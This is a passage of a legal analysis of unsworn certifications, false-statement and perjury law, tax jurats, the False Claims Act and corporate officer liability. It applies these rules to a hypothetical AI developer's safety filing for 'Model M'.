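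New York courts have built on this provision and on *Sullivan*. *People v Charvat* (New York Courts, 2005) confirms that nobody has to swear to a complaint that carries the notice. In *People v. Calderon*, a forgery prosecution, Massaro (1989) decided that a statement with the notice is the equivalent of a formal oath.

New York Courts' *People v Anzalone* quotes a 2017 appeal decision involving a regulator, *B & M Nachos Corp. v. New York State Liquor Authority*, which also called statements made under section 210.45 "the functional equivalent of a statement under oath". It would be risky to infer that every company filing with a printed warning now counts as sworn in New York. *Sullivan* described its notice as authorised by statute, but Maier observed that it did not directly address where the authority came from. Maier also cited *People v. Bromley*, a 1976 decision that found no authority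 for putting the notice on a defendant's written confession.

New York's newer affirmation for civil litigants, which refers to the penalties of perjury, is further evidence that a printed warning is not generally equivalent to an oath. The state would hardly have needed separate wording if a section 210.45 notice already made any document sworn. Even where a New York court accepts a form with a warning in place of an oath, someone who lies on it still faces the misdemeanour in section 210.45 rather than a perjury charge.

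Some other jurisdictions require an oath even when the document carries a warning. Police officers in Washington, D.C. often sign probable cause affidavits that warn of punishment for false statements, but the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission noted that officers must still swear to those affidavits before a court will receive them. *Sullivan* also concerned police papers meant to show probable cause, so the two jurisdictions treat similar documents differently. Whether a warning can replace an oath depends on the rule that requires the oath, and a company filing in several jurisdictions has to check the rule in each.

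### The EPA's "under penalty of law" certification

The EPA's water-discharge certification, at 40 CFR 122.22, is a signed statement under a warning. Suppose a plant manager signs it and reports a discharge of 20 milligrams of a pollutant per litre, knowing that the laboratory found 90. Prosecutors could charge the manager under § 1001, which carries up to five years in prison. They could also use the Clean Water Act's own false-statement offence, 33 U.S.C. § 1319(c)(4), which carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000 for a first conviction. Neither charge depends on the phrase "under penalty of law". The Clean Water Act offence is somewhat easier to prove, because it requires only that the manager acted knowingly, whereas § 1001 also requires wilfulness.

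Changing the phrase to "under penalty of perjury" might not be enough for a perjury charge unless the EPA also amended the rule, which requires a signed certification but not sworn support. The agency would gain less than it might expect, since the maximum sentence under § 1001 is already five years.

In many states a state agency runs the permit programme and receives these reports. A state prosecutor who wanted to use an unsworn-falsification law would then have to ask whether state law authorises the notice, the question on which the charges against Wagner failed.

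### The secure-software attestation form

More recently, federal agencies adopted a self-certification for companies that sell them software. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to publish its Secure Software Development Framework, which Crowell & Moring's *CISA Releases Draft Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* dates to February 2022. That September, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs federal agencies on the president's behalf, issued memorandum M-22-18. It required software companies to attest that they followed NIST's guidance.

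The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a common form for all agencies to use. According to JD Supra's *CISA Releases Proposed Security Attestation Form for Software Producers*, the draft called for the chief executive or a designee to sign, and CISA estimated that each form would take about 3.3 hours. The practices on the draft included using automated tools to check for security vulnerabilities. CISA received 110 sets of comments, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*, and published the final version with OMB on 11 March 2024.

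CISA's *Self-Attestation Common Form* (2024) warns, among the notices on its first page, that wilfully providing false or misleading information may violate § 1001. This warning is more specific than the EPA's because it names the statute, although it does not give the maximum sentence. An executive who signs the form is not swearing to anything, even though the word "attest" may sound like an oath. An executive who attests that the company uses automated vulnerability checks, knowing that it does not, therefore risks prosecution under § 1001 and not for perjury. The lie would be material because it could influence an agency's decision to use the software.

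In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew President Biden's instruction to write the attestation process into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in the industry took the withdrawal as a sign that the administration disliked the form. On 23 January 2026 OMB rescinded M-22-18 and its 2023 follow-up through M-26-05, a memorandum titled *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*.

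In the new memorandum, OMB criticised the old policy for imposing "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026), keeping agencies from developing their own requirements, and neglecting insecure hardware. These are objections to the form's usefulness, and OMB did not suggest that a false attestation had been hard to punish.

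Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that agencies may still use the form. They may also ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. If an agency requires one in a cloud platform contract, OMB advises it to specify that the list must cover the live system customers use.

The policy change did not affect § 1001. Knowingly signing a false attestation remains a potential crime, whether the executive signed it in 2024 or signs it today because an agency has kept the form. If an agency drops the form and accepts a vendor's assurance by letter, a deliberate material lie in the letter also falls under § 1001. However, the agency would lose a standard set of claims to compare across vendors, and prosecutors would lose a signed page showing that the executive had received a warning.

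## Validity and civil liability of unsworn certifications

A signature on a certification can have serious consequences even without a criminal charge. If the law specifies how a party must sign, a filing with the wrong signature, or none, may not count as a filing. A false certification can also cost a company millions of dollars in a civil case, where the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

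### Tax returns without the required signature

American taxpayers have thoroughly tested the rules on validity, some by accident and many to protest income tax. Under 26 U.S.C. § 6065, a federal tax return must contain, or come with, a written declaration that the taxpayer makes the return under the penalties of perjury. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) prints this declaration, called the *jurat*, on the form. A footnote in the Tax Court's *Watson v. Comm'r* (2007) gives the usual text, in which the signer declares the return true, correct and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief".

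Corporate officers once had to swear to their company's tax return. In *Lucas v. Pilliod Lumber Co* (1930), the Supreme Court held that a missing oath gave the government years longer to assess a company's tax. The company filed its 1918 return on 31 May 1919, setting out its income, deductions and credits, but nobody signed it or swore to it. The tax authorities kept the return for four years before asking the president and treasurer for an affidavit, which they supplied in September 1923. In October 1925 the Commissioner of Internal Revenue demanded another $963.34. The company argued that the five-year limit for assessing the tax had passed.

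Justice McReynolds held that the five-year period had not started in 1919. Congress had accepted the time limit only if the company filed a sworn return, and no official had the power to accept anything less. It therefore did not help the company that the authorities had held its unsworn return for years without objecting. A sworn estimate filed in March 1919 did not start the period either, because it was only tentative. Even if the affidavit of 1923 did start it, the government had until 1928.

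The rule still applied after returns no longer had to be sworn. In *Doll v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a federal appeals court followed *Pilliod* and let the IRS assess tax for 1954 after the usual deadline, because neither the husband nor the wife had signed the return and it therefore did not meet the statute's requirements.

This may seem harsh on a taxpayer who reported every figure correctly, but by signing the perjury declaration, the taxpayer vouches for the figures as well as identifying themselves. American income tax relies on people to calculate their own bills, and IRS lawyers have explained that the declaration connects the taxpayer's statement of what they owe with the agency's power to assess that amount summarily.

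A document can count as a return even if the taxpayer does not follow the official form exactly. The Tax Court, which hears disputes over federal tax bills, summarised the Supreme Court's decisions on this point, including *Pilliod*, in what lawyers call the *Beard* test. The document must:

1. contain enough data to calculate the tax;
2. purport to be a return;
3. represent an honest and reasonable attempt to satisfy the tax law; and
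4. carry the taxpayer's signature under penalties of perjury.

The test comes from the Tax Court's *Beard v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (1984), in which a taxpayer had altered the captions on his form to list his wages as "Non-taxable receipts". The court held that the altered form was not a return.

The test can also protect a taxpayer from the IRS. In an opinion that Tax Notes published as *Rejected Return Was Timely Filed for Overpayment Credit or Refund*, the Tax Court found that a form mailed on 14 April 2018 met all four requirements and was a valid return, although the IRS had rejected it. A return's validity doesn't depend on whether officials accept it; in *Pilliod*, officials kept a defective return, and it remained invalid.

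### Crossing out the perjury wording

Taxpayers who object to income tax have often tried to file a return without accepting the risk of perjury. In *Williams v. Commissioner* (2000), Judge Vasquez of the Tax Court traced how their methods had changed. Protesters first crossed out the whole jurat. Later ones deleted only a few words, such as "under penalties of perjury". Then they left the printed text alone and added to it. Lorin Sloan, for instance, wrote inside the jurat box that he had attached a "Denial and Disclaimer". In all these cases the court refused to treat the form as a return.

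On appeal, the Seventh Circuit called Sloan's case close, since a person can protest against a tax and still vouch for the figures. It sided with the IRS because the agency receives tens of millions of returns and could not process them if it had to work out what each taxpayer's additions to the jurat meant. The IRS may therefore resolve any doubt against the taxpayer who made the additions.

Williams, a veterinarian in Texas, tried to get around this by keeping his disclaimer away from the jurat. On his form for 1991, he reported a total tax of $41,586 and signed the jurat without altering it. He put an asterisk beside the amount owed, explained at the bottom of the page that his admitted liability was zero, and attached a statement denying that he owed the tax. Vasquez held that the disclaimer contradicted the jurat and left the signature without effect.

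The court's decision that Williams hadn't filed a return spared him the $8,587 penalty the IRS wanted for negligence or disregard of the rules, because that penalty applies only to taxpayers who have filed one. He still owed the tax, an addition for filing late and a further $5,000 for bringing a frivolous case. A regulator that treats a badly signed certification as void could likewise be unable to impose a penalty if its penalties apply only to certifications that a company has filed.

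Striking the perjuryclause from a tax return can cost a taxpayer money even when the rest of the return is complete. In *Billie James and Patricia Virginia Ledbetter v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a married couple struck "under penalties of perjury" from their joint returns for 1979 and 1980, but not from their 1981 return. The IRS treated the two altered returns as invalid and recalculated the couple's tax separately, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the Tax Court's decision against them.

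The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2005-18* (2005) gives two examples of returns that the agency treats as void. Taxpayer A crosses out the jurat and writes "void" across it. Taxpayer B signs under an intact jurat but writes at the top of the form, "I deny that I owe the tax shown on this return." The second example is harder to defend on principle, because B could believe that every figure is right and still think the tax unlawful. But under the *Beard* test, a return must also be an honest and reasonable attempt to comply, and courts rarely accept blanket denials of income tax.

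In *Watson*, Judge Halpern noted that writing "under protest" near the jurat does not by itself invalidate a return. Watson had done that on four returns, and the Tax Court might have excused that alone. For 1998 and 1999, however, he also attached long arguments that he owed nothing, and the court held those two returns invalid. It did not penalise him for failing to file in 2001 and 2002, because his income in those years was too low to require a return.

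### Which defects a filer can repair

Pilliod Lumber lost because a statute required the oath. An agency has more freedom to overlook mistakes in formalities that only its own regulations require. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Angelus Milling Co. v. Commissioner* (1945), and it was important in three recent refund cases.

George Brown and his wife, Ruth Hunt-Brown, claimed tax refunds of $7,636 and $5,061. Their lawyer signed the claims without attaching a power of attorney. The IRS rejected the claims for an unrelated reason, so the couple argued that it had waived any objection to the signatures. The Federal Circuit disagreed in *Brown v. US* (2022). Congress imposed the duty to sign and verify, so although the Treasury may make exceptions by regulation, an IRS employee can't waive the duty for one taxpayer by processing the claim. There was also no evidence that the IRS had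 noticed the problem, since the lawyer's signature was illegible.

Vensure HR, a payroll company that had paid more than $1.5 million in tax penalties, seems to have made the same mistake. Its lawyer signed six refund claims without attaching a power of attorney. But Vensure had faxed powers of attorney to the IRS the year before, and when the agency rejected the claims on their merits, it wrote to the lawyer under the authorisation it had "on file". The Federal Circuit treated this case differently in *Vensure HR, Inc. v. US* (2024) because the rule about attaching the authorisation comes from regulations and instructions, so the IRS could waive it, while the signature of the taxpayer or an authorised representative is required by statute. The court sent the case back to decide whether the IRS had waived the attachment rule.

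A signature supplied after the deadline can sometimes fix a defective filing made on time. In the Federal Circuit's *Dougherty Electric, Inc. v. US* (2026), a company asked for a refund of penalties and interest in a letter sent four days before the deadline. The letter lacked the required formalities, and the company supplied signed forms only months after the deadline. The court accepted the forms as a cure because the IRS had not yet rejected the claim. The cure covered only the argument in the original letter, so the company could not use the forms to add a new complaint that no supervisor had approved the penalties.

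Courts have also shown some flexibility over joint returns. The Tax Adviser's *Spouse's actual signature not necessary on joint return and extension forms* describes a Second Circuit decision that treated Om and Anjali Soni's joint return as valid even though one spouse had not signed it.

An AI developer could face similar questions if a statute forbade the release of Model M until an officer had filed the invented certification under penalty of perjury. If the officer forgot to sign, the developer might be in breach even if every figure was right, and an email from the regulator accepting the document might not help. If the officer signed but attached a letter denying that the law applied to Model M, the regulator could argue that the letter cancelled the declaration. Courts read tax deadlines strictly in the government's favour, but a court dealing with a safety filing might be more willing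 to excuse an honest mistake that the developer quickly fixed.

### False claims for government money

The False Claims Act is the main federal civil law against companies that lie to get public money. A person who knowingly presents a false claim for payment, or knowingly uses a false statement that is material to one, owes the government three times its loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 per claim. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf, in what are called *qui tam* suits, and keep part of the money recovered. The people who bring these suits are often employees with inside knowledge of the problem.

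A certification can make a claim false in two ways. In *express certification*, the company falsely states that it has complied with a law, regulation or contract term. In *implied certification*, the company sends an invoice that does not mention compliance but is misleading because the company has concealed a serious breach.

The Supreme Court accepted implied certification, within limits, in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, had a bad reaction to medication prescribed by a mental health clinic and later died of a seizure. Her parents discovered that most of the staff who had treated her lacked proper licences. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, using codes for specific types of therapy and identification numbers for specific professions. It never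 wrote that its staff were qualified, but anyone reading the bills would have assumed so.

Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous court, held that the clinic could be liable for this sort of half-truth. A company can be liable at least where its claim makes specific representations about the goods or services, and its silence about a material breach makes those representations misleading. He compared this to a job applicant who lists his past jobs and then "retirement", without mentioning that he spent it in prison for bank fraud. The court left open whether a request for payment without such representations could be enough.

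The breach must also be material. Under the Act, a falsehood is material if it tends to influence payment or could influence it, which resembles the test for perjury. But the court called the standard "demanding", and the government can't make a trivial rule material just by labelling it a condition of payment. If the government routinely refuses to pay companies that break a rule, that suggests the rule is material, but paying a claim in full while knowing that the company has broken the rule is very strong evidence that it isn't. An agency therefore weakens its future cases if it collects certifications but keeps paying companies it knows to be in breach.

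"Knowingly" here includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge, and the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the company actually believed. A lawyer's later argument that a reasonable person might have read the rule differently does not excuse a company that thought it was breaking the rule.

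The Act applies only where federal money is involved. If the developer files its certification only to get permission to release Model M, it has made no claim for payment. If it also sells Model M to a federal agency under a contract that requires the evaluations in Annex 1, and bills the agency after knowingly skipping them, the invoice could be a false claim. So could an invoice from a software vendor that bills an agency after falsely completing CISA's attestation form.

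### MORSECORP's cybersecurity score

MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 security controls for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Defence contractors assess themselves against the list and report a score. Under the Defense Department's method, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each control it has not implemented, depending on the control's importance. The lowest possible score is -203.

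MORSECORP admitted the main facts in its 2025 settlement, and the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* lists them. According to Foley (2025), the whistleblower, Kevin Berich, was the company's head of security.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| July 2022 | An outside consultant tells the company that its score is -142 |
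| January 2023 | Berich sues the company and its chief executive |
| About March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about the company's cybersecurity |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP updates its score |
| March 2025 | The parties settle for $4.6 million, of which Berich receives $851,000 |

MORSECORP reported a score six points below the maximum, which was 246 points too high on a 313-point scale. The score stayed in the government's system for about 29 months. MORSECORP knew what the consultant had found for the last 11 of those months, but corrected the score only after the subpoena arrived. Berich received 18.5 per cent of the settlement.

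MORSECORP did not admit that anyone there knew in January 2021 that the score was wrong. The government's case on knowledge is much stronger from July 2022, when the company received the consultant's figure and did not act on it. Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first False Claims Act settlement to rest on a defence contractor's failure to re-evaluate and promptly update its self-assessed score after an outsider found a lower one. On that view, a certification that was honest when the company made it can still create liability once the company learns that it is wrong.

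The $4.6 million settlement covered more than one inaccurate score, though. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations*, note that the claims ran from January 2018 to February 2023, starting three years before the company reported any score, and that its right to payment depended partly on its cybersecurity. MORSECORP admitted other failings, such as using an outside email host for more than four years without ensuring that the host met the required security standard. Until January 2021, it also lacked a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether these failings were material under *Escobar*.

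The case resembles claim (b) of the invented filing. A developer might report in good faith that Model M failed every test of its ability to help make a biological weapon, then learn six months later from an outside laboratory that the model passes when given better instructions. A regulator that wants to hear about the new result should write a duty to correct into the rule, with a deadline, rather than rely on an implied one.

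### New York's annual cybersecurity certification

Under 23 NYCRR 500.17, the New York Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses to file a statement by 15 April each year about their compliance with its cybersecurity regulation. A company must either certify that it materially complied during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. The requirement applies whether or not the company does business with the government.

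The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign. If the company has no chief information security officer, the senior person responsible for its cybersecurity programme signs instead. This pairs someone who can authorise spending with someone who should know whether the controls work, and makes it harder for either to blame the other. The company must have data and documents that support the certification, and must keep them for five years in case the department asks for them.

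A company that files an acknowledgement must identify each section of the regulation that it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has already done so. The department added this option in November 2023. Before that, a company with a known gap had no honest way to complete the form. Executives still have reason to be reluctant to sign an acknowledgement, since it gives the regulator a list of violations and doesn't promise immunity. But an executive who is unwilling to certify compliance can now file one instead of filing nothing.

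Several companies had by then paid for certifying compliance that they had not achieved:

- First Unum and Paul Revere, two related life insurers, agreed in May 2021 to pay $1.8 million. The department found that they had falsely certified compliance for 2018.
- National Securities Corporation, a broker licensed to sell insurance, agreed in April 2021 to pay $3 million. Its false certification was for 2019.
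- Carnival, the cruise company, held licences to sell insurance to its passengers. In June 2022 it agreed to pay $5 million, and the department found its certifications for 2018 to 2020 improper.

All three cases involved *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a user to prove their identity with something besides a password. The companies had not put it in place as the regulation required. The settlements also covered other violations, so we can't tell from the sums what a false certification costs on its own.

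In each case the department was investigating a breach of employees' email accounts. When investigators asked what protection the company had, the answer contradicted its certification. A company with the same gap that had not been breached could have kept certifying for years. This weakness would be even more serious for AI filings if a regulator could learn that an evaluation result was false only after an accident.

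### Broken public promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a false unsworn certification, whether it was signed for a regulator or attached to an invoice. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

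The FTC has repeatedly used this power against companies that claimed to belong to a data-transfer framework between the European Union and the United States. EU law restricts the export of personal data, and these frameworks let American companies receive it if they promise to follow a set of privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck down the first two, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. The third, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. Under all three, a company certifies itself to the US Department of Commerce, renews the certification every year and publicly declares that it follows the principles. Joining is voluntary, but the FTC can enforce the public declaration once a company has made it.

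The simplest cases concern companies that falsely claimed to be members. In January 2014 the FTC announced settlements with twelve companies that had let their Safe Harbor certifications lapse while still advertising them. They included three American football teams, the Atlanta Falcons, Denver Broncos and Tennessee Titans. In September 2017 it settled with three more companies, Decusoft, Tru Communication and Md7, which had claimed to participate in Privacy Shield without completing the application. The FTC could prove these cases by comparing a web page with the Commerce Department's list of members, without inspecting anybody's data.

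It is harder to show that a genuine member broke the principles. In a case that settled in 2020, the FTC alleged both kinds of falsehood against RagingWire, a data-centre company. It alleged that the company had kept advertising its membership after it lapsed and, while still a member, had not carried out the annual check that its privacy practices matched its promises.

The same law could apply to a developer that posted the invented certification on its website. If the developer falsely stated that it had run the evaluations in Annex 1, the FTC could fairly easily disprove the statement from the developer's records, and the statement might well matter to a business choosing a model. The claim that the remaining risk was acceptable would be harder to challenge, unless the FTC could show that the developer had no reasonable basis for making it.

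The penalty for a first offence is often light. Companies in the data-transfer cases typically paid nothing and accepted an FTC order, usually lasting twenty years, not to misrepresent their participation again. Breaking the order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation, so the serious financial risk begins only after a first offence has led to an order.

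## When a certification is false, and who answers for it

The formality of a certification affects which crime a signer commits by lying in it. But whether an officer swears to it before a notary or puts it in an ordinary letter, prosecutors have to prove much the same two things, that the statement was false and that the officer knew it. A certification can therefore badly mislead a regulator without being criminal under these rules, because it is literally true or because the officer didn't know it was false.

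A statement is *false* if it does not match the facts. It is *literally true but misleading* if every word is accurate but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion from it. An *honest mistake* is a false statement that the signer believes. An *opinion* conveys a belief or judgement without claiming certainty, so it can prove wrong without being a false statement of fact.

| Kind of statement | Example from the invented filing | Criminal under a law that punishes only knowing false statements? |
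|---|---|---|
| Knowingly false | The officer puts training compute below 10^26 after reading a log that shows three times as much | Yes |
| Literally true but misleading | Annex 1 lists nine evaluations with reassuring results and leaves out a tenth with an alarming one | No, unless the form asked for every evaluation |
| Honestly mistaken | The compute figure is too low because an engineer forgot a stage of training, and the officer doesn't know | No |
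| Opinion | The officer calls the remaining risk acceptable, and a disaster follows | No, unless the officer did not believe it or knowingly supported it with a false fact |

### Literally true answers

The literal-truth rule for perjury comes from *Bronston v. United States* (1973), in which Samuel Bronston, testifying as a witness, mentioned his company's Swiss bank account but not his own. The company made films in Europe and had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. Bronston had kept his personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and written cheques on it for more than $180,000.

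The trial judge told the jury that an answer that was not literally false could still be perjury if it amounted to a false statement in context. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected that instruction. The perjury statute punishes a witness who states something he does not believe, and Bronston had only implied something he did not believe. Burger also feared that people would be less willing to testify if juries could convict them by guessing what they had meant to imply.

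In a footnote, Burger discussed the trial judge's example of someone who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, says five. He doubted that this answer was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. A developer that ran 50 evaluations and wrote "five" on a form asking for the number would therefore have trouble relying on *Bronston*.

According to the other footnote, the law of fraud goes further than perjury law in punishing true statements arranged to deceive, because a fraudster chooses what to include, whereas a witness answers a lawyer's questions. A regulator that prints specific questions on a form is roughly in the lawyer's position but can't follow up. When a developer writes its own annex, however, it selects and arranges everything in it, so the main reason for leniency in Bronston doesn't apply. Section 1621 would still require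 a false statement, so the regulator would need a different law to punish the omission.

### Laws that punish false statements but not misleading ones

In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court made a similar distinction for a crime that doesn't involve an oath. The statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1014, prohibits knowingly making a false statement to influence certain lenders and agencies, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

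Patrick Daley Thompson, later a Chicago alderman, borrowed $219,000 from a local bank in three loans but signed paperwork only for the first, which was for $110,000. After the bank failed, a loan servicer working for the FDIC sent him an invoice for $269,120.58, including interest. He replied that he had no idea where that number came from and that he had borrowed $110,000. According to Howe, in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges*, he argued that he had stated only what he had borrowed and had not said it was all he owed. A jury convicted him, and he served four months in prison.

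The appeals courts had disagreed about such cases. The Sixth Circuit took a narrow view of what counted as a false statement under § 1014, while the Seventh Circuit let juries convict without a literal falsehood, according to *Thompson v. United States* (2026), a law school commentary. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, sided with the narrow view. He reasoned that "false" means not true, and that Congress had used the word "misleading" in other statutes when it wanted to cover more. NBC Chicago quotes his example of a tennis player who says she "won the championship" when her opponent forfeited, a statement that is true but may mislead people.

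The decision may not have helped Thompson much. The court accepted that context matters in deciding whether a statement is false, and it sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit to consider whether a reasonable jury could have found that Thompson's statements were false. Sidley's *Misleading Statements Aren't (Always) False* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, points out that the indictment also accused him of saying that any higher amount was incorrect, which would have been plainly false. Justices Alito and Jackson added that the jury had convicted him after the trial judge told it to do so only if the statements were false.

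A legislature can avoid the problem by banning misleading statements or omissions as well as false statements. Mayer Brown's *The Supreme Court Continues Its Recent Trend of Rejecting DOJ’s Broad Reading* (2025) lists the federal hoax statute, a consumer product tampering statute, and section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act among the laws that do so. The securities provision covers people who obtain money by leaving out a material fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. If a filing law used similar wording, the developer that left the alarming evaluation out of Annex 1 could no longer defend itself by showing that every result it listed was accurate.

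Section 1001 is somewhere in between, because it covers concealment as well as false statements. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of Anthony Sabaini, a Homeland Security agent who had stolen cash from drug dealers and concealed material facts from the government. *United States v. Sabaini*, Casemine's commentary on the ruling, interprets it as refusing to extend *Thompson* to concealment. However, courts usually treat silence as concealment only when there is a legal duty to disclose. A regulator can create that duty with a rule requiring developers to report every evaluation.

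Fraud charges are a less promising alternative, mainly because the mail and wire fraud statutes require a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state gambling licence was not property while the state still held it, so lying to get one was not mail fraud. Courts would probably treat permission to release an AI model the same way. The statutes also do not mention omissions, but according to the law firm Benesch, nearly every federal appeals court has accepted fraud by omission in at least some contexts.

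### When an opinion can be false or misleading

Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing-home residents. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which it twice said it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers untrue statements of material fact and misleading omissions, and doesn't require buyers to prove intent to deceive.

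Justice Kagan, writing the main opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor released a sharper one last month. Her claim is an untrue statement of fact, even though the mistake is innocent. If she had said "I believe" they had the highest resolution, it would have been true, because she did believe it. The pension funds accepted that Omnicare sincerely believed its contracts were legal, so they could not win simply by proving that the contracts were illegal.

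An opinion can still contain a false statement of fact if the speaker does not hold it or supports it with an untrue factual claim. If the executive says she believes her televisions are the sharpest because they use a patented technology that competitors lack, and the company has no such patent, she has made a false statement of fact.

An opinion can also mislead readers about what it rests on. Readers of a formal filing expect some meaningful inquiry behind an opinion, even though they don't expect every opinion to prove correct. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful could mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite. But it does not have to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior colleague objects, leaving out the objection does not make the opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer turns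 out to be right.

Omnicare warned that this approach would expose companies to unpredictable liability and discourage them from sharing opinions. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that an investor must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge that the filing left out, which it called "no small task". It also thought that sellers have strong reasons to keep sharing opinions. The court sent the case back to decide whether the pension funds had identified such an omission. They had alleged that one of Omnicare's lawyers warned of a "heightened risk" in a particular contract.

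Kagan quoted an English judge, Lord Justice Bowen, who said in 1884 that when one side knows the facts best, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. An AI developer likewise knows more about its systems than its regulator does. Section 11 protects investors, so a regulator could not use it against a misleading safety filing, but a court could apply Kagan's reasoning to a filing rule that bans misleading omissions. If a rule covers only false statements, the regulator would have to show that the signer did not hold the opinion or had supported it with an untrue fact.

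### What the signer claims to know

In a large company, the officer who signs has usually learned most of the facts from other people. Many forms therefore qualify the statement with "to the best of my knowledge", which limits the claim to what the signer knows.

The qualifier "to the best of my knowledge" makes little difference in a criminal case, because prosecutors have to prove knowledge anyway. It can matter a great deal under a civil law that imposes liability without fault. Kagan's chief executive would be liable for an innocent mistake about televisions if she stated it as fact, but not if she stated it as a belief. The qualifier could likewise protect an officer who reported a compute figure that an engineer had miscalculated.

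The phrase *after reasonable inquiry* adds a claim about what the signer did before signing. Federal courts require such an inquiry from people who sign court papers. Business Guides, which published trade directories, accused a competitor of copying and cited ten listings that it said contained errors it had planted. The judge's law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten had no errors. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a sanction of $13,865.66 against the company, because believing its accusation did not excuse its failure to check it.

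An officer can't avoid the word "knowledge" by deliberately staying ignorant. The Supreme Court defined *wilful blindness* in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. A person is wilfully blind if he or she:

1. believes there is a high probability that a fact exists; and
2. deliberately acts to avoid learning of it.

The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. An officer who suspects that Model M's compute passed 10^26 operations and tells the engineers not to total it would be in a similar position. An officer who never thought to ask is careless but not wilfully blind, and the phrase "after reasonable inquiry" is meant to cover that officer.

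### The company's liability and the officer's

Federal courts generally hold a company criminally responsible for what an employee does as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Suppose an engineer falsifies a result in Annex 1 to keep the release on schedule, and the officer signs in good faith. The officer has committed no crime, but the company may be criminally responsible for what the engineer did. The engineer could also be charged for causing an innocent person to submit a false statement.

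The law is less settled when no single employee knows enough to see that a certification is false. For example, one team may know how much compute the main training run used and another how much later training added, but nobody adds the two figures. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury combine what different employees knew. The D.C. Circuit rejected that approach under the False Claims Act in a 2010 case about Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor that had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission it had no conflicts of interest. The court worried that a jury could combine several people's innocent knowledge to find that the company knew something.

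This gap is a good reason to require a named officer to sign. The officer then has a personal incentive to ask both teams for their figures before the company files.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley certifications

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to try to make top executives responsible for company accounts. A month earlier, the SEC had ordered the heads of large companies to swear to their recent filings. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign two separate certifications.

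| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | To the officer's knowledge, the report has no material untruth or misleading omission, and the accounts fairly present the company's finances | The report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects |
| Controls | The officers are responsible for internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and audit committee about serious weaknesses and certain frauds | Nothing separate |
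| Knowledge qualifier in the required text | Yes, for accuracy | No |
| Main consequence if false | Civil action by the SEC | Up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for certifying while knowing the report falls short; up to 20 years and $5 million for doing so wilfully |

Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, but prosecutors can charge wilful violations of the securities laws generally. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit confirmed that the SEC can sue an officer who signs a false certification, as well as one who fails to certify. Section 906 does not define how certifying "willfully" differs from certifying while "knowing" that the report is defective, though the difference can double the prison sentence.

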